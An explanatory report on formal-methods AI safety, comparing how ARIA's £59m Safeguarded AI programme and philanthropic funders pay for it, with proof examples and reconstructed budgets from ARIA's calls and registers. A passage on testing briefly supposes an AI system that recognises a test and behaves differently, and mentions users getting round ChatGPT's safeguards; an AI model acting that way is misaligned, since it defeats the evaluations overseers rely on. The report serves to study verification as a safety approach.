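# ARIA and philanthropic funding for formal-methods AI safety compared

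## What is formal-methods AI safety, and who funds it?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating precisely what a system must do and proving that it does it. Engineers already use them on aircraft controllers, operating-system kernels and other systems whose failure would do serious damage. In formal-methods AI safety, researchers try to prove or calculate bounds on the harm that an AI system, or something it produces, can do. Some writers call this work provable, verification-based or guaranteed-safe AI.

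Public and charitable funders both support formal-methods AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59m, and several philanthropic funders, most of them American, also support AI safety research. Comparing the two is easier with an understanding of what the money pays for and what funders mean by the sums they state.

### A program, a property and a proof

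Take an invented program that controls a medicine pump. A nurse types in a dose in milligrams, and the program passes a number to the motor:

```
dose(request):
    if request > 50, return 50
    otherwise, return request
```

The hospital wants the result never to exceed 50, whatever whole number the nurse types. A tester would try a few numbers and find that 10 gives 10, while 50, 51 and 4,000 all give 50, but that checks only four inputs. If the machine stores the request as a 64-bit integer, there are about 18 billion billion possible requests, and a computer trying a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

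A proof covers every possible request at once. If the request is greater than 50, the program returns 50. Otherwise, it returns the request itself, which must be 50 or less. These are the only two cases, so the program never returns more than 50. To make the argument formal, someone writes it in a language strict enough for another program, a proof checker, to confirm that each line follows from the earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the proof omits either case, the checker rejects it.

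For real software, the proof may be enormous and can take experts a long time to find, but checking it is far easier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, compares the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. It puts the size of a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People in the field therefore see fast progress in AI as a help, because even an untrusted AI system can search for the proof when the checker will reject a bad one. Nora Ammann builds on this division of labour in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026 as director of ARIA's programme.

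People still have to check the wording of the property. If someone types −20 into the pump, the program returns −20, which satisfies the property because it is no greater than 50. The proof is valid, but the motor has received a nonsensical instruction. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the proving, people will have to focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions, since everything else depends on them.

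Tests have a different weakness, in that they cover only what somebody thought to try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing can still support a numerical estimate of risk. In their example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. It also assumes that road conditions stay as they were during the test, so the estimate no longer applies if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around the cars. An AI system that could recognise a test and behave differently during it would invalidate the inference.

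### World model, safety specification, verifier

The hospital needs to know that the patient will not receive more than 50 mg in an hour, and the proof above does not establish that. A nurse who presses the button twice in ten minutes can deliver 100 mg, even though the program behaves as proved at each press. Proving anything about the patient also requires a mathematical description of the pump, the clock and the nurse.

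That description is one of three parts that Dalrymple and colleagues say every guaranteed-safe system needs. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the pump, the world model would cover the motor, the hour and the button; the specification would be the 50 mg limit; and the verifier would be the proof checker and whatever found the proof.

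In the paper's framework, the specification should encode society's tolerance for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the side of caution where it cannot be exact. The guarantee can be a proof of perfect safety, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or, when nothing better is available, an estimate that provably converges on such a limit with more computation.

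They also grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ad-hoc testing at 1, automated red-teaming (a program that searches for inputs that make the system misbehave) at 4, and a proof short enough for a human to read and check at 10. They think strong guarantees start at level 8.

Nobody needs to understand how a neural network works if the verifier can establish that its output is safe. A project can therefore belong to the field without proving anything about the network itself, as long as it proves something about the code, design or control signal that the network produces.

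### The trouble with the world model

The main objection, which Andrew Dickson makes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that mathematical proofs work on systems of symbols, and the world is not one. His best example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to establish that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't crash the software. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so flawless verification would not reduce the other four-fifths.

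Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading group simulated twenty minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world over short periods.

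Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this, and they include the doubt about the world model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification inside the model should meet it in reality over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, that gives about 90% over a hundred steps and about 37% over a thousand. So an imperfect model can still support a guarantee, but the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs, which is quite close to Dickson's "short periods". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods, watching at run time for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready. The value of ε has to be estimated from evidence about the world, and the current disagreement is over whether anyone can do that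 credibly for a system that deals with people as well as motors.

The world model handles people with a technique from computer science. It lists everything the nurse might do instead of predicting what she will do, and the proof has to hold for every possibility. This is feasible for the pump, because a timer that stops the motor once it has delivered 50 mg in the past hour works no matter how often anyone presses the button. A chatbot's users could react in vastly more ways, and a specification that held for all of them might permit the chatbot to write almost nothing.

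They also argue that an AI system must be able to predict the world to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans reliably, so if such a system can exist, accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but humans cannot audit a model inside a neural network. Their remaining argument is harder to dispute, since every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

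A comment published with Dickson's essay objects that his argument about DNA attacks a more ambitious proposal than the paper makes, since the paper describes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The objection is partly right, but the same paper also describes an AI agent that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound, and Dickson's point about trillions of cells is relevant to that proposal.

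The practical record is better for software. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that attackers have broken some verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. ARIA's programme now aims first at cybersecurity, where much of the "world" is other software. This focus makes the field's funding harder to add up, because verified software may not count as AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to build verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for working on AI safety.

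### ARIA and the charitable funders

The UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* established ARIA, and the section that creates the agency came into force on 25 January 2023, according to Parliament's annotated text. The Act allows ARIA to give particular weight to research that combines large potential benefits with a high risk of failure. The Secretary of State funds ARIA through grants, and ARIA can pass the money on as grants, loans, investments or prizes to recipients in the UK or abroad. It can attach conditions, including repayment. Ministers can direct ARIA on grounds of national security, but they cannot dissolve it before 2032. ARIA must prepare accounts each year, which the Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's chief auditor, examines before they go to Parliament.

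ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes the agency as an independent public body, sponsored by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with a "Programme Director-led" model. According to ARIA's *Our team* page, the agency hires a technical expert who picks a neglected research field, which ARIA calls an opportunity space, and then finds, funds and directs the researchers in it. ARIA's *How we work* page says that the directors allocate the funding. Safeguarded AI was first directed by David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, who joined with ARIA's first directors in October 2023. His successor, Ammann, is a co-author of the paper. The UK's public funding in this field has thus followed one research agenda, directed by people who helped write it.

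On the charitable side, several funders run programmes in AI safety or in AI for mathematics that could hold such work:

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a large US funder that draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants that come largely from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.
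- The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals.
- The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, makes grants alongside its campaigning; its co-founder Max Tegmark is another co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper.
- Schmidt Sciences spends money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt.
- Renaissance Philanthropy runs a fund for AI in mathematics with the trading firm XTX Markets.

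### One grant, four sums

Funders measure their funding in different ways, as a hypothetical grant shows. In January 2025, a funder sets aside £10m for research on verified software. On 1 July, it signs a two-year grant of £1.2m with a university. The work costs £50,000 a month. The university sends an invoice after each quarter, and the funder pays about a month later. The funder's financial year ends on 31 March 2026. The project disappoints, and the funder ends it on 30 June 2026, halfway through.

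| Term | What it measures | On 31 March 2026 | On 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | the sum the funder has set aside | £10m | £10m |
| Award | the sum in the signed grant | £1.2m | £1.2m, half of which the university will never receive |
| Spending | the cost of work done so far | £450,000 | £600,000 |
| Payment | money that has left the bank | £300,000 | £600,000 |

All of these figures are correct. But if a charity signed an identical grant on the same day and published only the award, someone comparing the first funder's budget with the charity's award would wrongly conclude that the first funder was more than eight times as generous.

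ARIA's own figures come in several of these units. The £59m is a budget, which can change. Ammann reports that ARIA shifted £18m from AI training to tools for formal verification, and ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it dropped a planned funding call for control systems in the physical world. Awards appear in ARIA's lists of contracts and grants above £25,000, with VAT included where it applies. For example, ARIA (2025) lists a 24-month grant to Cornell University for climate research at its full £464,395 on the day of the award. ARIA's annual accounts record spending. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, writes in the annual report that the agency has "committed" over £500m across its programmes, which could refer to approved budgets or signed contracts.

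## What was ARIA's £59 million meant to pay for?

ARIA planned Safeguarded AI as linked strands and advertised the money for each in funding calls. The sums it published in 2024 and 2025 add up to about £54m of the £59m. In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the largest award, an £18m grant for machine learning, and in 2026 it moved the programme's practical work from areas such as power grids to cybersecurity. The headline figure stayed at £59m, but the sums ARIA has published since then appear to add up to more.

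### What each strand was for

An electricity grid, an example from Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme, shows how the strands fit together. Suppose a grid operator wants an AI system to decide, minute by minute, which power stations and batteries should supply the country. A mistake could black out a city, so the operator wants a guarantee.

The first requirement is a mathematical language that can describe power stations, weather and demand, including how uncertain each of them is (TA1.1, theory). Programmers then need to write software that stores those descriptions and checks proofs about them (TA1.2), and engineers who aren't mathematicians need a way to read and correct them (TA1.3). Social scientists have to settle how large a risk of a blackout is acceptable and whose opinion counts (TA1.4). An AI system has to help write the description, plan how to run the grid, and find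 a proof that the plan keeps the risk below the limit (TA2, machine learning). Finally, a company has to use the result on a real grid (TA3, applications).

Dalrymple wanted each of the three technical areas to answer a particular kind of sceptic. TA1 was for people who think nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the real world. TA2 was for those who accept that this can be done but think an AI system trained to meet such a statement couldn't compete with an ordinary one. TA3 was for people who think the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway.

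He also hoped to change the calculations of the players racing to build advanced AI. His thesis includes a simple game-theoretic model of their choices. In it, they currently believe that AI with guarantees would take 30 years of research and earn about 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI, so they have no reason to agree to wait for it. If a successful programme changed those beliefs to 13 years and 6%, each player would do best by cooperating as long as the others did too. The numbers are assumptions, but the reasoning explains why a programme about proofs set aside money for grids and supply chains, since theory alone was unlikely to persuade anyone that the research could take 13 years instead of 30. Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive at the time, made a similar argument in ARIA's launch announcement (2024), saying that a proof of concept would change how people think about AI safety.

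### Adding up the calls

| Strand | Date of call | Teams planned | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory (TA1.1) | April 2024 | 10–16 awards | up to £3.5m, for the first year |
| Applications (TA3), phase 1 | August 2024 | about 10 | £5.4m |
| Social science (TA1.4) | October 2024 | 2–6 | £3.4m |
| Software and interfaces (TA1.2 and TA1.3) | February 2025 | 3–6 | £14.2m |
| Machine learning (TA2), phase 1 | April 2025 | up to 5 | £1m |
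| Machine learning (TA2), phase 2 | June 2025 | 1 | £18m |
| Applications (TA3), phase 2 | planned for 2026 | 2–4 | £8.4m |
| Total | | | £53.9m |

The last figure before the total is slightly uncertain because ARIA's applications call put the second phase at £8.4m in the summary and £8.2m a few pages later. The lower figure would make the total £53.7m.

The other sums are firmer, but ARIA did not promise to spend exactly those amounts. Its tender notice described the £3.4m for social science as an "estimated budget" and reserved the right to add money, scope and time to any contract. In the call for software and interfaces, ARIA planned to review every team after 12 months, when it could close or expand projects. It expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards but later listed 22 funded projects, which would average about £159,000 each if the first year's £3.5m had covered them all.

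That leaves about £5m of the £59m without a call. Some of it was probably for theory after the first year, because the theory teams were due to deliver their full language specification in September 2026, more than two years after their call opened. Another year at the same rate would cost £3.5m. ARIA also planned a second social-science call on how Safeguarded AI would affect society, according to *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration* by Innovate UK Business Connect, a service that advertises research funding. Together these could account for the whole gap, though ARIA may have been holding some money in reserve or including the programme's running costs in the £59m.

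ARIA's funding calls show roughly how it divided the money. Machine learning had the largest award, nearly a third of the £59 million. Theory, software, interfaces and social science together had £21.1m, and applications had £13.8m.

### Why ARIA cancelled its largest award

ARIA wanted the £18m to build an institution as well as pay for research. In its April 2025 call, it said one non-profit, new or existing, would host the whole machine-learning agenda. The organisation would adapt leading AI models to write world models, reason from them, check plans for safety and train controllers. ARIA thought people could misuse these abilities, so it judged bidders on their security and how they would decide what to publish or release, as well as on their science.

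The process had two phases. In the first, ARIA would pay up to five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a proposal. Anyone could then apply for the £18m by 1 October 2025, including teams not funded in the first phase. ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. It didn't expect to cover the whole cost. It described the £18m as money to "kickstart" the work and asked bidders how they would raise funds elsewhere, and Dalrymple's original thesis had hoped for a partner to share the cost. If outside funding had come through, this strand would have been the most obvious place to combine charitable and public money.

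In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, were consistent with this. He now expected that, with or without ARIA, commercial models would acquire many of the abilities the £18m was supposed to develop. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose no team. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could drop the competition so close to the deadline until the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and Gur approved the decision on a call.

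This is a reasonable argument for a small funder to make. ARIA had already asked bidders to allow for general AI progress when forecasting their results, so it knew that the field might overtake them. The evidence since then mostly supports Dalrymple on software, as language models can now write many formally verified programs without anyone having built a special institution for that purpose. ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call cites a test in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27% in the proof language Lean.

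But those tasks came with the specification already written. The cancelled strand was also supposed to help experts describe a grid or a hospital accurately enough for a proof to be useful. Dickson doubts this part of the approach. Success at writing programs is weaker evidence that such help will emerge by default. Ammann considers it an open question how quickly the methods will spread from cybersecurity to engineering and decision support.

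Better commercial models don't replace the institution either. The teams writing the programme's software were due to hand over its maintenance in August or September 2027 to the organisation that won the £18m. With no such organisation, somebody else has to maintain the code when the programme ends, and Ammann's thesis includes its maintenance and governance among the problems she is still trying to solve.

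### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA next dropped the second phase of the applications strand, though it let the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few. It had funded nine teams in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs move through them. Under the original plan, teams like this would have competed for a share of the £8.4m to turn a pilot into a product.

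ARIA gave its reason on the programme page. The strand was meant to show companies a safer way to release powerful AI, by giving customers solutions that had passed a gatekeeper's checks instead of a general-purpose chatbot. That could greatly reduce risk only if dangerous models weren't openly available by other routes, and ARIA concluded that this assumption was false. Ammann adds in the revised thesis that she no longer expects international agreement on gatekeepers in time. Both reasons weaken Dalrymple's game-theoretic hope more than they weaken the mathematics. If the players won't agree to wait, it makes more sense to harden the systems that a hostile AI would attack.

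ARIA declined to fund verified software in its first applications call in 2024, but two years later verified software was the programme's main application. In 2024, ARIA thought that AI researchers already regarded verified software as possible and valuable, while its own mission was to change what people believed could be done. It promised a separate call open to such proposals, but the programme's focus was on physical systems.

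Ammann published the new plan in May 2026. She moved the £18m to TA1, which she now calls tooling, and described it as fully funded. She also renumbered the strands, so "TA2" means machine learning in documents from 2025 and applications in those from May 2026 onwards. Anyone comparing awards by strand number alone could easily attribute money to the wrong strand.

The larger tooling budget is for software that many AI agents can use at once. Existing proof tools are designed for a human writing one proof at a time. Ammann wants a shared store of models and proofs in which each agent works on its own copy and later merges its results with the others'. An agent could save a theorem only if the checker accepted its proof. She compares the most ambitious version to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis of modern databases.

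She also reported that some money for applications was still unallocated, and on 20 May ARIA opened a £20m cybersecurity call. ARIA wanted three to six "Blue Teams", each with roughly £2.5m to £3.5m, to build important software and prove that it has certain security properties. A separate "Red Team", with £2m to £3m, would try to break their software. ARIA included the Red Team because, as with the medicine pump, a Blue Team's proof may be correct while its description of an attack leaves something out.

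The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies for six weeks, the Red Team attacks for one, and both sides' results help determine a new target in the final week. Teams should expect to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle. A team working from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027 would fit in eight cycles, so it could spend £1.6m on computing, around half of its award. In 2025 ARIA meant to pay one organisation to adapt AI models for proving, but it now pays several teams to make heavy use of whatever AI is available.

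ARIA justifies the call by arguing that proofs take much less work with AI. Engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify the seL4 kernel's 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that rate, verification only makes sense for a few small, critical programs.

ARIA has since announced £22m for eight projects, a little more than the £20m it advertised. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme page doesn't name the teams or make clear whether the Red Team is among the eight. If all eight are Blue Teams, the average award is £2.75m, within the advertised range. The call has stayed open, and ARIA's *Funding* page still describes it as a £20m call for three to six teams. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the deadline for a second round, with decisions due on 30 November, though ARIA may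 fund nobody in that round.

### Why the headline is still £59m

ARIA kept the £18m from the cancelled award in the programme, so it had no need to announce a smaller budget. It hasn't explained how everything it has announced since then fits within the original £59m.

| Strand | Calls of 2024–25 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, software, interfaces and social science | £21.1m | £39.1m, if all of the £18m was added |
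| Machine learning | £19m | £1m |
| Applications other than cybersecurity | £13.8m | £5.4m |
| Cybersecurity | none | £22m |
| Total | £53.9m | £67.5m |

The new total is £8.5m above the £59m headline figure, even though it excludes the second cybersecurity round, theory funding after the first year, and extensions to the early application projects. Using the advertised £20m instead of £22m would still leave the total £6.5m above the headline figure.

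One possible explanation is that ARIA awarded less than it advertised in the earlier calls. But without the two large second phases, those calls total only £27.5m, so the awards would have to be almost a third smaller than planned. That seems unlikely, at least for theory, where ARIA funded more projects than it expected. Or some of the £18m may have gone to cybersecurity after all. Ammann says she moved it to tooling, but doesn't say how much of it the tooling teams have received.

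The budget may also have grown. ARIA's programmes can cost from £10m to £100m, so £67.5m would be well within its normal range, and the press line "backed by £59m" could be out of date. An overlap between the tooling and cybersecurity money, or an increase that ARIA hasn't announced, would explain the figures better than small awards would. The calls alone don't establish which of the two is right.

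The programme began in ARIA's Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space. It now belongs to Trust Everything, Everywhere, alongside Scaling Trust, a £49.8m programme that builds tools for AI agents to deal with one another securely. Any spending figure ARIA reports for the whole of the new space will include both programmes.

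## How much has ARIA awarded and spent so far?

By 31 March 2026, ARIA had spent £16.9m in the opportunity space that held Safeguarded AI, equal to 29% of the programme's £59m budget. It had signed about £43m of awards by the end of June 2026, and the £22m it has since announced for cybersecurity appears to take total awards past £59m.

### What the accounts include

ARIA's accounts divide its research spending by opportunity space. For the Mathematics for Safe AI space, ARIA recorded £2.323m in the year to March 2025 and £14.554m in the year to March 2026, a total of £16.877m. Spending rose sixfold mostly because ARIA signed its first theory awards in August 2024 and its largest contracts a year later. In the second year, the space had the fifth-highest spending of ARIA's 14.

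These figures cover more than Safeguarded AI. ARIA also makes seed grants of up to £500,000 in each opportunity space. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for October to December described the seed grants planned for Mathematics for Safe AI as "outside of the main programme framework". ARIA expected to spend up to £5m on them. By March 2026 it had signed at least 13, worth £4.4m, with recipients such as the University of Glasgow and Redwood Research, a US AI safety organisation.

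The accounts don't separate the seed projects' spending from the programme's. If every seed project had spent its whole grant by 31 March 2026, the programme itself would have spent about £12.5m, or 21% of £59m. If each had spent its grant evenly over its term, the figure would be about £14m, or 24%. So 29% is an upper limit for Safeguarded AI itself.

ARIA also counts workshops as research spending when it can attribute them directly to a programme. Elsewhere in the accounts it puts "programmatic workshops" under engagement and communications, and it doesn't explain how it chooses. This hardly matters for Safeguarded AI, because the sums are small: ARIA expected to spend £40,000 on an event for the funded teams in early 2025 and another £40,000 on a workshop venue that summer.

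The cost of running the programme is a bigger omission. The research figures exclude ARIA's staff costs, which were £10.4m in 2025–26, and its other operating costs of £13.3m, which included £2.3m for outside specialists who help programme directors manage awards. If each opportunity space bore these costs in proportion to its research spending, Mathematics for Safe AI would have cost another £2.7m in 2025–26 and £2m the year before, bringing its two-year total to about £21.5m. This is a crude way to share out overheads, but it gives an idea of their size.

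### The awards, quarter by quarter

ARIA publishes a register of its larger contracts and grants every quarter, and it labels most research awards with a programme or an opportunity space. The table lists every award labelled "Safeguarded AI Programme" in seven of these registers, which cover July 2024 to June 2026 except October to December 2025.

| Quarter | Recipients and sums (£000) | Awards | Total |
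|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2024 | Oxford 682, 243, 89 and 89; Birmingham 596; Topos UK 475; Ashgro 345; Glasgow Lab for AI Verification 335; York 307; Topos US 305; University College London (UCL) 289; Strathclyde 257; Sussex 230; Kent 226; Edinburgh 225; Tallinn University of Technology 148 and 84; Bristol 137; Manchester 97; two individuals 68 and 52; Pisa 65 | 22 | £5.35m |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | HASH 818; UCL 259; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy 86 | 3 | £1.16m |
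| Jan–Mar 2025 | Oxford 769 and 500; Birmingham 624 and 583; Mind Foundry 549; Exeter 504; Net AI 502; York 460; Meaning Alignment Institute 299; Centre for Future Generations 153; Lindus Health 119 | 11 | £5.06m |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | Warwick 1,151; AI & Democracy Foundation 850; Adjoint Labs 575; Metaculus 497; Edinburgh 283; HASH 44; Institute for Law & AI 34 | 7 | £3.43m |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Obsidian Systems 3,998; Ink & Switch 3,202; HASH 3,040; Topos UK 1,439; Topos US 1,141; Zeroth Research 994; UCL 760; Recursive Safeguarding 107; Manufacturing Technology Centre 100 | 9 | £14.78m |
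| Jan–Mar 2026 | Timaeus 186 | 1 | £0.19m |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | none | 0 | £0 |
| Total | | 53 | £29.97m |

Two of these 53 entries probably don't belong in the total. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September lists a grant of £89,484 to the University of Oxford twice, with the same date and length, which is likely to be a clerical error. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, and the table also has 22 awards that look like theory if we leave out the second Oxford entry and include the grant UCL received that November. The registers contain mistakes, and the latest register gives another programme's grant to Oxford as "£4,421,2940".

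The other entry is the £44,099 for HASH in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for April to June. It was for a one-month letter of intent, and the £3.04m contract ARIA signed with HASH six weeks later probably includes that amount. Without these two entries, the total is £29.84m.

The quarterly figures can be added together, although ARIA left VAT out of its July to September 2024 register and has included it, where it applies, ever since. All 22 of that quarter's Safeguarded AI awards were grants, which normally carry no VAT in the UK. When ARIA enlarged the Topos UK grant in 2026, the original value implied by the figures with VAT was within £30 of the 2024 figure without it.

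ARIA isn't registered for VAT, so it can't reclaim the VAT that UK companies charge on its contracts, and up to a sixth of such a contract goes back to the Treasury.

The registers are less reliable for small awards and for changes to existing ones. They omit awards of £25,000 or less. ARIA reports an increase to an existing award only if it exceeds half the original value, so ARIA could add nearly £2m to the £4m Obsidian Systems contract without reporting it. It also doesn't report when it cuts an award or ends one early.

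### Did ARIA award what it advertised?

The registers don't divide Safeguarded AI into strands, but the dates and lengths of the awards make most of the divisions fairly clear.

- **Theory:** 22 awards worth £5.5m, against the £3.5m that ARIA advertised for the first year.
- **Applications, first phase:** nine awards signed between December 2024 and February 2025, worth £4.8m, against £5.4m. ARIA funded nine teams, and eight of these awards last 15 months.
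- **Software and interfaces:** seven awards from ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September, worth £14.6m, against £14.2m.

The match for software is the weakest because it includes every award from that quarter except two three-month ones. Those two, to Recursive Safeguarding and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, may have paid for proposals for the £18m machine-learning award that ARIA later cancelled. The social-science awards are harder to identify because several small policy-research contracts date from the same months.

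The total ARIA has awarded is more certain than its breakdown. ARIA's 2024 and 2025 calls, excluding the two large second phases, came to £27.5m, and by the end of September 2025 it had signed awards worth £29.7m. So ARIA did not award much less than it advertised, which would have been one explanation for why its announced sums don't fit within £59m.

### The money added to existing awards

Since September 2025, ARIA has put most of the new money into awards it had already made. These increases are easy to miss because the registers don't label them by programme. The April 2026 entry for HASH lists only a "Research Contract Agreement", which ARIA increased by £5,690,528 to £6,508,662. Before the increase, the agreement was worth £818,134, exactly the value of the Safeguarded AI contract HASH signed in December 2024.

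The same subtraction identifies most of the others in the January to March and April to June editions of ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026).

| Recipient | Original award | Added in 2026 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HASH | £0.82m | £5.69m | £6.51m |
| Galois | £0.18m | £3.21m | £3.38m |
| Ink & Switch | £3.20m | £1.71m | £4.92m |
| Topos UK | £0.48m | £1.45m | £1.93m |
| Birmingham | £0.62m | £0.89m | £1.51m |
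| Topos US | £0.30m | £0.38m | £0.99m |
| Total added | | £13.3m | |

Two of these are less certain. Galois, a US formal-methods company, started with a seed grant, so its extra £3.2m may not come from the programme's budget. Topos US matches by name only. Its award was worth £617,188 just before the increase, about £312,000 more than in 2024, so ARIA must have enlarged it once already, probably in late 2025. ARIA also added £1.17m to an award at UCL, but the table leaves it out because its original value matches none of UCL's Safeguarded AI grants.

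ARIA dropped the applications strand's £8.4m second-phase competition, but it has now added £6.6m, more than three-quarters of that amount, to the first-phase projects at HASH and Birmingham without a new competition. The registers list a wider scope for both projects but don't describe the extra work, so HASH may be building general tools instead of continuing with pharmaceutical supply chains.

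The increases in the table account for at most £12.4m of the £18m that Ammann moved to tooling, assuming all of them except Birmingham's were for tooling. If HASH's increase was for applications, the limit falls to £6.7m. The rest of the £18m could be in increases too small for ARIA to report, in the registers for late 2025, or in awards it has yet to sign.

HASH, Ink & Switch, Obsidian Systems, Galois and the two Topos institutes now hold about £27m, over 60% of the total ARIA has signed for the programme. HASH alone has two contracts worth a combined £9.5m, more than a fifth of the total. By comparison, the average theory award was about £250,000.

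### More than £59m?

| | Sum |
|---|---|
| New awards, without the two doubtful entries | £29.8m |
| Increases to existing awards | £13.3m |
| Cybersecurity awards that ARIA has announced | £22m |
| Total | £65.2m |

This total is a little below the £67.5m that ARIA's calls and announcements suggest, and it comes from different evidence. It could still be too high. Without the uncertain increases for Galois and Topos US, it would be £61.6m. If the £59m budget excludes VAT and ARIA paid VAT on all its contracts with UK companies, the total would fall by about another £2.1m, still leaving about £59.4m in awards.

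They also leave nothing for the second cybersecurity round, or for the £10m that ARIA expects to put into a joint rolling call for Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, with the first agreements due in December. The total also excludes anything ARIA signed in the last quarter of 2025. The omission is probably small, because ARIA had no competition due to finish in those months after it cancelled the machine-learning award, but including any missing agreements could only raise the total.

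ARIA probably hasn't counted the same money as both tooling and cybersecurity, because it signed every increase except Galois's before the cybersecurity call opened on 20 May 2026. The best explanation is that the budget has grown and ARIA still uses the old figure in public. ARIA may instead expect some teams to receive much less than their awards, which its contracts allow.

### How firm is an award?

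ARIA can end any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice. Ink & Switch, for example, has a 42-month contract worth £4.92m, or about £117,000 a month at an even rate. If ARIA gave notice, it would owe the company roughly £230,000 for those 60 days, plus anything outstanding for work already done, but not the rest of the contract's value.

Across all its programmes, ARIA had agreements worth £514.1m on 31 March 2026 and had yet to spend £370.4m of that. Because of the break clause, the £370.4m doesn't count as a binding commitment under public-sector accounting rules. ARIA disclosed it anyway because the sums are large.

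ARIA spent £152.3m of the £183.9m it was allowed in 2025–26, and says it doesn't try to spend up to its limit. Its chair, Matt Clifford, writes in the annual report that programme directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect their funding. So an ARIA award is best read as a maximum, and the recipient has to keep justifying the funding.

The Safeguarded AI teams seem to be spending a little more slowly than their awards allow. By 31 March 2026, ARIA had signed about £35m of awards in the opportunity space, including seed grants, and had spent £16.9m of it, according to its accounts. Many of the projects still had years to run, but if every team had spent evenly over the length of its award, ARIA would have spent about £20m by then. New projects often start slowly while they hire, which could explain the gap, as could a few awards that ended early. The actual and estimated spending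 are close enough to suggest that the registers aren't missing anything large from before that date.

### Following the payments

ARIA normally pays teams in arrears, after verifying their claims for what they have spent. In a few exceptional cases, it pays in advance.

This means ARIA always owes its teams money and has to estimate how much in its accounts. On 31 March 2026, it had recorded but not yet paid £28.7m of research costs across all its programmes, equivalent to 22% of the year's research spending. Where a team hadn't yet submitted a claim, ARIA estimated the cost from the team's quarterly reports and a model of how earlier projects had progressed. If the same 22% applied to Mathematics for Safe AI, about £3.3m of the £14.6m was unpaid at the end of the year, and some of that was an estimate. The auditor had no observations on the accounts, and any error should be corrected the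 following year as the claims arrive.

The registers also list every invoice above £25,000 that ARIA has paid. ARIA labels nearly all of them "Research Project" without naming the programme, so the only way to identify payments for Safeguarded AI is by the recipient's name.

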